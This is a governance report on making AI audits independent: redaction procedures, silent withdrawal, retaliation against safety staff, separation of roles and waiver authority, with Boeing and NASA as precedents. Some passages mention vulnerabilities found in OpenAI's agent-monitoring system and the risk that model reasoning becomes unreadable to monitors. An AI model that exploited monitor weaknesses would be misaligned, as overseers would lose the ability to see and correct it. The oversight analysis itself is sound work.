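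A contract can make changes to an evaluator's report traceable, though it cannot remove the evaluator's worry about whether it will be invited back. METR gave the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The benefits agency could also give the vendor a week with the draft, and have the auditor log every change and who asked for it. If the oversight office could read the log, the vendor would find it harder to get "the model fails the cap" changed to "the model has room for improvement".

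### Separating secrets from findings

Companies have good reasons to keep some information out of an audit report. According to METR's list of publications, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks in 2026 testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing full instructions for exploiting such flaws before anyone fixes them would make the system less safe. Reports can also expose customers' data, legal advice or methods that took years to develop, and a developer that expects to lose its trade secrets will show an auditor as little as it can.

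A company can fairly ask how an auditor stores data and who can open it, because evaluators can be targets too. METR has disclosed that attackers stole a key giving access to public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a firm holding several developers' files would attract more determined thieves.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED guidance on a Canadian government site, recommends maximum transparency by default. Readers need enough detail to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators need enough to repeat it where feasible.

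Protecting a developer's secrets conflicts most with publishing an auditor's findings when the same fact is both a secret and a finding. For example, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists certain architecture details among those Anthropic can redact. But if a new design made a model's reasoning unreadable, people could no longer monitor the model by reading its reasoning, and outsiders would need to know. METR could publish that monitoring had become less reliable and leave out the design that caused it.

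An opinion column in Financial Express draws the line between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment. It proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when disclosure could enable harm. A contract could turn that into a procedure:

1. The contract lists what the company can ask to remove: personal data, legally privileged material, details that would help someone cause harm, and specified trade secrets.
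2. The company identifies the exact words and the category they fall under. Damage to its reputation or sales is not a category.
3. The auditor removes the detail but keeps the conclusion, in more general terms if necessary.
4. The report marks each removal, gives its category and explains whether it weakens the published evidence.
5. If the two sides disagree, an independent reviewer decides within ten working days. Meanwhile the auditor publishes the rest of the report and notes the disagreement.
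6. Someone with the power to act on the findings, such as the agency's oversight office, gets the full version.

For the second step, information is probably not a secret if the company would gladly publish the same kind of information when it was favourable. A vendor that advertises 98 per cent accuracy cannot call its 91 per cent accuracy for self-employed applicants a trade secret. But it could reasonably object to publishing the exact combination of answers that makes the model approve an application, because fraudsters would copy it.

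All four engagements satisfy parts of this procedure. Apollo's terms do not allow redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, which is the most important part of the second step. However, OpenAI can ask to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may sometimes have to accept Apollo's conclusion without seeing that evidence. Anthropic's categories are narrow, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Neither arrangement appears to have an independent reviewer, so public criticism is the evaluator's main remedy.

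For the Frontier Risk Report, companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Outsiders cannot check whether METR judged every case correctly.

Auditors can mark redactions without revealing much. When a reader asked what METR had removed from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of it had affected METR's conclusions. A list that short could go in the report itself.

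### Leaving before publication

Companies taking part in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. The report covers four companies, but readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

Suppose ten companies join a similar exercise and four of them have serious weaknesses. If two of those four withdraw after seeing their private results, the public report will cover eight companies, two of them with serious weaknesses. Even if every statement in it is accurate, readers will think that 25 per cent of the group has serious weaknesses, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

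METR offered the silent exit because it needed the companies' cooperation, and it said openly that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. This was probably a reasonable concession for a first attempt, because the companies had no duty to take part and a report on four willing developers is more useful than no report. The same term would be a bad one for a recurring audit or an audit that a customer relies on.

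A stronger clause would let a company withdraw freely until it received its first results. If it withdrew after that, the auditor would publish the company's name, the date it withdrew and the reason it gave. The auditor should also be free to resign and publicly explain why, because a company that blocks access may prefer a quiet resignation to a critical report.

Delaying an audit report can have the same effect as suppressing it. If a vendor holds up a report for six months, saying it is checking facts, it may have replaced the model by the time the report is published. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow timely publication, private staff interviews, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The benefits agency could require publication within 30 days of the first complete draft. Its purchase contract should also require the vendor to cooperate until the audit ends,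 and allow the agency to withhold payment if the vendor does not.

### Protection from retaliation

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. Reuters reports that it calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI laboratories and protection from retaliation.

For outside evaluators, retaliation usually means losing access or being sued. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that providers commit not to take legal action and let outside evaluators report flaws anonymously. These commitments help people who find problems without being invited to look, but they do not stop a provider from declining to invite an embedded team back. A contract for several audits, with a short list of grounds for ending it early, protects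 such a team better.

The company's own employees have more to lose. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

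Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies ever sharing any. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

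OpenAI denies this. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter covered, and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company had earlier told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside firm.

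The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, perhaps because it prefers to keep employment matters private. The researchers can report what OpenAI told them, but they may not know everything the investigation found, and they have their own reputations to defend. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, though it was narrower in scope than METR had wanted.

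The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true. An engineer who has seen METR's main contact lose his job, apparently over his conversations with METR, will hesitate to volunteer anything. Other OpenAI employees would have less reason to worry if they knew exactly what Korbak was allowed to share and which rule he had broken.

A contract can give employees some certainty about dealing with the auditor. It should name the employees who deal with the auditor and list what they may share without asking. If an employee shares something outside the list by honest mistake, the company should respond by correcting it. Before it disciplines anyone for contact with the auditor, the company should give written reasons to the employee and to a reviewer outside the employee's chain of command. The company could still dismiss someone who sold trade secrets to a rival, but it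 would have to show the reviewer that they had done so.

At the benefits agency, the same protection should cover caseworkers, who know most about the model's mistakes and depend on their managers for promotion. The auditor should interview them privately and keep their names out of its notes to the agency. In an office of five, managers may still work out who complained about a particular case, so the auditor should speak to all five and report only what is supported by the records or by more than one caseworker.

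## Separating the roles inside the deploying organisation

Even with a good contract, an outside auditor examines the benefits agency's model only from time to time. Between audits, the agency's own staff manage the vendor, read the test results and decide what to do about them. The agency has eight roles to fill:

| Role | What the person does | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Decides to use the system and answers for its results | Programme director |
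| Builder or vendor manager | Builds the system, or manages the company that does | Contract manager in the programme |
| Requirement setter | Sets safety requirements, such as the 2 per cent cap on wrong decisions | Agency head |
| Tester | Runs the tests that the launch decision relies on | Internal reviewer, with analysts from outside the programme |
| Internal auditor | Checks whether everyone else has done their job | Internal oversight office |
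| Waiver approver | Decides whether to excuse a missed requirement | Chief AI Officer |
| Risk acceptor | Signs for the harm that remains | Programme director |
| Stop authority | Suspends the system | Nobody yet |

### Which roles one person can hold

Eight roles make 28 possible pairs, and few small organisations can give each role to a different person. No one should hold two roles if one involves checking or excusing work done in the other.

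| Pair | Can one person hold both? | Reason or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| System owner and waiver approver | Never | The owner gains from the system running, and signing a waiver is quicker than fixing a fault |
| System owner and tester | Never | The owner will tend to read doubtful results favourably |
| System owner and requirement setter | Never, for safety requirements | The owner could loosen a requirement instead of asking for a waiver |
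| Vendor manager and tester | Never | A failed test may show that the manager chose or supervised the vendor badly |
| Tester and waiver approver | Never | The tester could excuse a failure before anyone else heard of it |
| Waiver approver and risk acceptor | Never, for the same shortfall | One person's judgement would replace two |
| Internal auditor and any other role | Never | The auditor would have to audit their own decisions |
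| System owner and risk acceptor | Yes | The owner must read the internal reviewer's comments before signing |
| System owner and vendor manager | In a small organisation | Someone else confirms that the vendor has met the contract before it gets paid |
| Requirement setter and waiver approver | Yes | The auditor sees every waiver and every change to a requirement |
| Tester and stop authority | Yes | Someone else decides when to restart |

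It is reasonable for the system owner to accept the risk, because someone has to take responsibility for the wrong decisions that remain, and the person who wanted the system has the least excuse for avoiding it.

Letting more people approve a system makes it easier to launch a bad one, but that risk does not apply to the authority to stop a system. Each extra person with that authority makes a bad system easier to catch, so the programme director should have it but should not be the only person who does.

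Suppose a charity with three employees uses AI to decide who gets emergency grants. The first employee could own the system, manage the vendor and accept the risk. The second could set the requirements and approve waivers, and the third could run the tests and stop the system. If the charity used an outside auditor instead of an internal one, it would fill all eight roles without giving anyone two that must be kept separate. Two employees would not be enough, because the owner, the tester and the waiver approver must be three different people. A charity with only two employees could ask a trustee to decide on waivers.

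### Reporting lines, budget, pay and dismissal

Giving the roles to different people achieves little if one of them is the others' boss. If the charity's first employee is also its director, the other two may hesitate to fail a system that the director wants.

The benefits agency should ask who appraises the tester, the internal auditor and the waiver approver, and who sets their pay, controls their budgets, and can dismiss or transfer them. A role is not independent if any of these powers belongs to the programme director or to someone whose own targets depend on the model.

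The reviewer's budget is easy to overlook. A programme director who cannot dismiss the internal reviewer might still cut the testing budget until the reviewer can afford only 200 cases, too few to show whether the model breaches the cap. The review would then be nearly useless, even though the director had put no pressure on the reviewer.

The internal oversight office should write the reviewer's appraisal, and the director may add written comments. The agency head should fix the testing budget before the year starts. Anyone who wants to dismiss or transfer the reviewer should first have to give the oversight office written reasons. The agency should avoid choosing a reviewer on a two-year posting from the programme, because that person will soon work for the director again.

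All these reporting lines still end at the agency head, as they must in any single organisation, so internal separation can't replace an outside auditor.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Boeing's history shows what can go wrong when people hold an independent role but answer to ordinary managers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, does not have enough staff to check every part of a new design, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve parts on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees and supervise them directly, but under an arrangement Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them.

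Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 the US House transportation committee published its investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It found that in an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

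In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such pressure may have kept the four silent, or they may have thought the test was a routine step in development. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so reporting directly to the regulator might not have been enough.

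Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a company selects, and the law forbids company supervisors to interfere with that person's work. The FAA also assigns its own specialists to advise the people selected. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the order of layoffs.

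More than five years after the first crash, managers still had some influence over pay, even though Boeing had changed the reporting lines and Congress had banned interference. The benefits agency should decide at the start who sets the reviewer's pay, because this is much harder to change later.

### The three lines model

Many large companies use the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model so that checkers have a different boss from the people they check. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the model. The first line provides the product and has the main responsibility for managing its risks. The second line helps the first with expertise, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors.

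For an organisation that provides AI, *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the first line to the department that develops and operates the system, the second to risk management and the third to internal audit. In the benefits agency, these would be the programme, the internal reviewer and the oversight office.

The second and third lines give a board different information. As Schuett explains, a chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports how far the board can trust that assessment. The benefits agency's reviewer might report that the model gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, while the oversight office reports that the test behind that figure left out self-employed applicants.

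Schuett argues that AI developers need this third line because directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them only what they want to hear. At most developers, the people who build a model also run many of its tests, and they have strong reasons to release it quickly. Internal auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, challenge overly favourable interpretations, and check whether the company follows its own safety policy or only appears to. They could also receive reports from employees who fear retaliation. When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function, judging by public information.

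A fair objection to internal audit is that it adds layers without adding power. Internal auditors cannot block a launch, and Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Audits can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the methods.

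A board can also lack power in practice. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them had to resign after criticism from staff and the public. Schuett takes this as a warning about directors who lack reliable information, though he admits that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. It is also a warning about directors who cannot enforce their decisions, since better information would not have helped them much if the staff had still sided with Altman.

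It is better to give a veto to the second line than to internal auditors, who would have to audit their own vetoes. The benefits agency could decide that a failed review stops the launch unless the waiver approver signs a waiver. The oversight office would then count how often waivers were signed and examine the reasons.

Developers also have to decide where to find internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a tension between independence and information security. A hired firm has fewer ties to the company's managers, but hiring one exposes the company's secrets to more people. The outside audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would partly overlap with internal audit, since they would examine how a company makes safety decisions, and the board could receive the unredacted report.

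### What the White House Accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of checks, which resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
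2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no government agency to supervise it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

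The signatories left the most important details of the external audit open. The Accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define their independence, prescribe how they should test or require anyone to publish the results, according to an analysis on Mondaq. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the Accord's text clearly shows these omissions.

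The second layer, the internal team, reports to the board committee, but the signatories did not say who manages the team from day to day. If the head of research sets its pay and can dismiss its members, the team lacks the independence from management that a third line needs. The team also has to make sure that problems get fixed, but if it designs the fixes, it will be checking its own work the next time it tests the controls.

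The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace any director on such a committee. The Accord also doesn't specify what a committee should do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The commitment to fix problems doesn't specify whether the model keeps running in the meantime. None of the four layers names a waiver approver or a person with the power to stop a model, so each company can still leave both decisions to its chief executive.

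### Who can overrule the companies' safety bodies

OpenAI and Anthropic had their own safety bodies well before the Accord. The power of these bodies depends on who appoints them, what they can block and who can overrule them.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can block | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Nothing; it makes recommendations | The chief executive or a delegate |
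| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | A model release | Presumably the Foundation's full board |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Training or deployment that needs the officer's approval | Presumably the board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its existing trustees | Nothing directly; it elects and removes some directors | A large enough majority of shareholders |

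OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it reviews a model's most dangerous capabilities and advises whether the safeguards are good enough for deployment. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The same person makes the final decision on deployment, accepts the remaining risk and can act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it.

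One executive can reasonably own the system and accept its risk. But this executive also chooses the reviewers and can go ahead when they find the safeguards inadequate, which amounts to granting a waiver. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the executive also has the main say over the requirements. Only the board can reverse these decisions.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These limits are useful, but unless the board intervenes, the executive who would benefit from a quicker release decides whether OpenAI has met the risk condition.

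In the arrangement's favour, OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation on a model's capabilities. A chief executive who ignored the group would therefore struggle to hide that from staff.

The Safety and Security Committee is the stronger check because the chief executive does not appoint it. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release. But it still relies on managers for much of what it knows, a problem Schuett wants internal audit to solve.

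These arrangements may be changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The 2025 framework made the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The word "may" could be loose drafting, but if it means that review is now optional, whoever decides which models go to the group has more power than the group does.

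Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and must tell the board about policy breaches that pose material risks. That month Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He knows the models well, but as chief science officer he also helps to build them, so his appointment combined the roles of builder and approver. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the officer's powers may have changed.

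The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the business. Anthropic designed it so that trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, although Anthropic chose the first ones. Schuett notes that the Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and that the board must approve changes to the policy. The Trust can therefore replace those directors if they neglect safety, but this is a slow remedy if a dangerous model is due for release within days. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

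None of the four bodies is independent in both how its members are appointed and how it works day to day. The two that the chief executive does not control, OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust, have the least direct access to the evidence. An internal audit team that reported to them directly would help, as long as managers could not set its pay or choose what it examined.

### The Chief AI Officer's conflict

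The benefits agency's Chief AI Officer has the worst conflict of interest. MeriTalk reported in 2025 that OMB requires this official to "champion" the agency's AI goals. A White House fact sheet said the officers would now serve as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". But the same officer decides whether to waive the safeguards that OMB requires for high-impact AI.

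The officer also sets up the independent review process, certifies the pilots that may skip it, and hears from officials who think a listed use is not high-impact. An officer keen to get the model running could therefore weaken the review before the programme director needed a waiver.

There is a case for letting the officer who promotes AI also approve waivers. The officer probably understands AI better than anyone else at the agency's senior level, and a public scandal would damage the cause. An official with no interest in AI might refuse every waiver, including one that would help applicants. But refusing a waiver causes problems sooner than granting one. If the officer refuses, the director complains the same afternoon and the backlog grows. If the officer agrees and the model makes 400 extra wrong decisions a month, the harm reaches applicants gradually, as individual decision letters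 arrive.

OMB assigned the waiver power to the Chief AI Officer, so the agency can't simply give it to someone else. Asking a deputy to handle waivers would change little, since the deputy would work for the same advocate. The agency could instead require a second signature from an official whose job is to protect applicants, such as the head of its civil rights office. If the two disagreed, the agency head would read both opinions and decide. Until then, the model would have to meet the requirement or stay out of use.

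The agency head should also not appraise the Chief AI Officer on the number of AI systems in use, because every waiver the officer refused could then count against them. The internal oversight office should receive a copy of each waiver and check whether the officer ever refuses one.

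## Assigning the authority to approve waivers

A second signature from the head of the civil rights office protects applicants only if that official can judge a waiver request and refuse it. The approver must not be the person requesting the waiver or anyone who is responsible for the system's schedule or cost. At the benefits agency, this rules out the programme director and a finance chief who has promised savings from the model.

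The approver also has to understand the evidence. A civil rights lawyer who cannot tell whether a test on 200 cases is big enough will have to trust whoever explains it, so the lawyer needs a statistician who does not work for the programme. The approver must also be able to refuse a waiver without penalty, so the programme director should have no say in the approver's appraisal, and nobody should give the approver a target for the number of systems launched.

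Finally, someone other than the waiver's approver should accept the remaining risk. An official who does both may approve a weak case because they are willing to take the blame.

OMB's requirement that the Chief AI Officer decide on waivers applies only to OMB's own minimum practices. The benefits agency itself set the 2 per cent cap on wrong decisions, so it can choose any suitable approver for waivers of the cap.

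### Six waivers before Challenger

NASA learned the importance of these conditions from two accidents. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In cold weather, rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets.

Engineers had already found that hot gas was damaging the rings. After a flight in April 1985 on which the damage reached a backup ring, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed a launch constraint, so the shuttle could not fly until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported in 1986 that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or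 the waivers.

Mulloy could waive the constraint he had imposed, and he was also responsible for having boosters ready on time. He had technical reasons for thinking the joint would hold, and each safe flight seemed to support them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared relying on past safe flights to playing Russian roulette. Even a fault that destroyed one flight in ten would leave a 53 per cent chance of six safe flights in a row. Because the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence, an approver should ask for new evidence before renewing a waiver.

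### Columbia and the waivers nobody reviewed

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had also struck a booster in October 2002, but managers gave that event a milder label than "in-flight anomaly", so they did not have to resolve or explain it before the next launch.

The board that investigated the accident also counted the shuttle's waivers. Of 4,222 items in the most critical categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, 3,233 had waivers. NASA had left more than 36 per cent of those waivers unreviewed over the previous ten years. Some of the waivers were probably harmless, because engineers cannot give every part of a spacecraft a backup. But when 77 per cent of the most critical items have waivers, a manager can no longer take a waiver as a sign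 that something is unusual.

The engineering authority that the board recommended would control waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly, so managers could not relabel a problem to avoid dealing with it. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

### The system NASA built

In 2005 NASA gave the authority to approve waivers to senior engineers with formal warrants, each responsible for a system or technical field. It soon replaced them with a broader arrangement that has two separate lines of authority, both starting from the Administrator, the head of NASA. In one, programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and results. In the other, technical authorities for engineering, safety and health oversee the requirements in their fields and decide whether to allow departures from them. The programmes they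 check do not fund them.

If a departure puts people in danger, the technical authority must agree to it, the manager must accept the risk, and those people or their representatives must consent. Applicants for income support bear the risk of a waiver much as a crew does, but nobody can ask 40,000 applicants a month for their consent. The civil rights official can represent them to some extent, and the agency could also consult a claimants' organisation before it approves a large waiver.

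NASA's arrangement is looser than the one the board wanted. Many of its technical authorities work at NASA's centres, under directors who also want their centres' programmes to succeed. Still, an early test of the new system went better than the decisions before Challenger. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come loose from parts of its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and took responsibility. Both men accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

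Discovery's safe flight in July does not prove that Griffin was right, but this time the person making the decision knew about the objections, and everyone could see who had made the decision. NASA promoted Scolese to associate administrator the following year, so opposing the launch evidently did not ruin his career.

### From request to revocation

The benefits agency could handle waivers in seven steps:

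1. **Request.** The programme director names the requirement, the reason for missing it, the dates and the number of decisions the waiver will affect.
2. **Evidence.** The internal reviewer supplies the test results and estimates how many people the waiver could harm if the programme's assumptions are wrong.
3. **Compensating measure.** The director proposes a substitute safeguard, and the reviewer checks that it would catch the same kind of failure as the missing one.
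4. **Approval.** The possible harm determines who must agree.
5. **Expiry.** On the end date, the system meets the requirement or stops. A renewal needs new evidence.
6. **Publication.** The agency publishes the requirement, the reason, the dates and the compensating measure before the waiver takes effect.
7. **Revocation.** The approvers can end the waiver at any time, and it ends automatically if the system breaches a limit written into it.

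The reviewer should make the estimate in the second step because a director who wants the waiver will tend to choose a low figure. For the fourth step, the agency might use these levels:

| Extra wrong decisions if the assumptions fail | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Chief AI Officer and head of civil rights, with the agency head deciding if they disagree |
| 501 to 2,000 | Chief AI Officer and head of civil rights, with no appeal against a refusal |
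| More than 2,000 | Both of them and the agency head |

A larger waiver needs more people's consent, and this principle matters more than the exact figures. The agency head also wants the backlog cleared, so he or she can refuse a larger waiver but cannot overturn someone else's refusal. The levels also give the director a reason to ask for less, because a smaller request needs fewer signatures. To stop the director from splitting one large request into several small ones, the agency should count all waivers in force for the same system together.

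### A 90-day waiver in numbers

Suppose the outside auditor cannot start for three months, and the programme director asks to launch the model without independent testing until then. In the vendor's test, the model gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, the most the agency allows. The true error rate is 5 per cent, which the test understated because it left out many applicants with irregular earnings.

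The model makes 40,000 decisions a month, or 120,000 in 90 days. An error rate 3 percentage points higher than assumed therefore means 3,600 extra wrong decisions. The approver can reduce this number by limiting how long the waiver lasts or how many applications the model may decide:

| Terms of the waiver | Decisions | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days at full volume | 120,000 | 3,600 |
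| 30 days at full volume | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| 90 days, capped at 10,000 decisions a month | 30,000 | 900 |
| 30 days, capped at 10,000 decisions a month | 10,000 | 300 |
| 90 days at full volume, renewed three times | 480,000 | 14,400 |

Under the volume cap, caseworkers would have to handle the other 30,000 applications each month, and some people would wait longer for money they are owed. A 30-day limit achieves little by itself when the auditor needs three months to start. The director would ask for a renewal on day 30, and an approver with no new information would probably sign again.

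A good compensating measure would supply that information. Caseworkers could decide a random sample of 1,000 applications from the first two weeks without seeing the model's answers. They should find about 20 mistakes by the model if its true error rate is 2 per cent, and about 50 if it is 5 per cent. The waiver could end automatically if they found more than 35, which would happen about 98 times in 100 at a 5 per cent error rate and almost never at 2 per cent.

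By then the model would have made about 19,000 decisions, with 570 extra errors instead of 3,600, and the agency could correct them. At half an hour per application, the check would take 500 hours, or about seven caseworkers for two weeks. This assumes the caseworkers decide correctly, so a second caseworker should review any application where the first disagrees with the model.

Separate waivers can do more damage together than their individual estimates suggest. Suppose the agency also has a rule that caseworkers must check every decision, and that they catch half of the model's mistakes. The director asks to waive this rule too, because the checks are slow. Over 90 days, the results would be:

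| Waivers in force | Wrong decisions that reach applicants | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0 |
| Independent testing only | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Caseworker checks only | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Both | 6,000 | 4,800 |

An approver who assessed the two requests separately would expect 3,000 extra wrong decisions, but the true total is 4,800. Each estimate assumes that the other safeguard is still working. The approver should therefore estimate the combined harm from all of a system's waivers whenever someone requests another one.

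### What federal policy requires

Under M-25-21, a Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of OMB's minimum practices for a specific AI application or component only if following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials, assess the risks of that system in its context and put the decision in writing.

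The risk ground might apply to a hospital that would otherwise have to switch off a useful warning system until it finished an assessment. The operational ground is easier to abuse because OMB does not define an "unacceptable impediment", so the programme director could describe almost any backlog as one.

The officer cannot delegate the decision to anyone lower down. He or she must keep a central record of waivers, certify each year that every waiver is still valid, and reassess a waiver if the system or its use changes significantly. The officer must report the scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver.

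Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, or state that they have no waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave them until 3 April 2026 to publish summaries of active waivers. An agency that keeps a system out of its public inventory must still publish how many of its systems have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

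The ban on delegation makes it clear who is responsible, and publication lets outsiders challenge the reasons. But OMB does not require an end date or a compensating measure, and it sets the same level of approval whether a waiver could affect ten people or ten thousand. Waivers also do not need OMB's approval, so the model could have made 40,000 decisions by the time OMB received the benefits agency's report, and 480,000 by the first annual certification.

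Both grounds for a waiver come from the Biden administration. Young (2024) stated them in the same words as the 2025 standard in M-24-10, the memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, whose title begins *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, calls the 2025 standard broader and more permissive, but the two texts do not support this.

The more important changes affect how an agency can exclude a system from the rules without a waiver. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a system on the list of presumed high-risk uses was not high-risk. The officer had to document a risk assessment first and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" can make that decision by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision, but has to show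 it to OMB only on request. As before, the agency must publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it.

M-24-10 also let agencies ask OMB for a single extension of up to one year. They had to explain why they could not comply, how they were reducing the risk in the meantime and how they would eventually comply. This was a better procedure than the waiver in either memorandum because OMB had no backlog of its own to clear and could not renew the extension.

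### What agencies' records show

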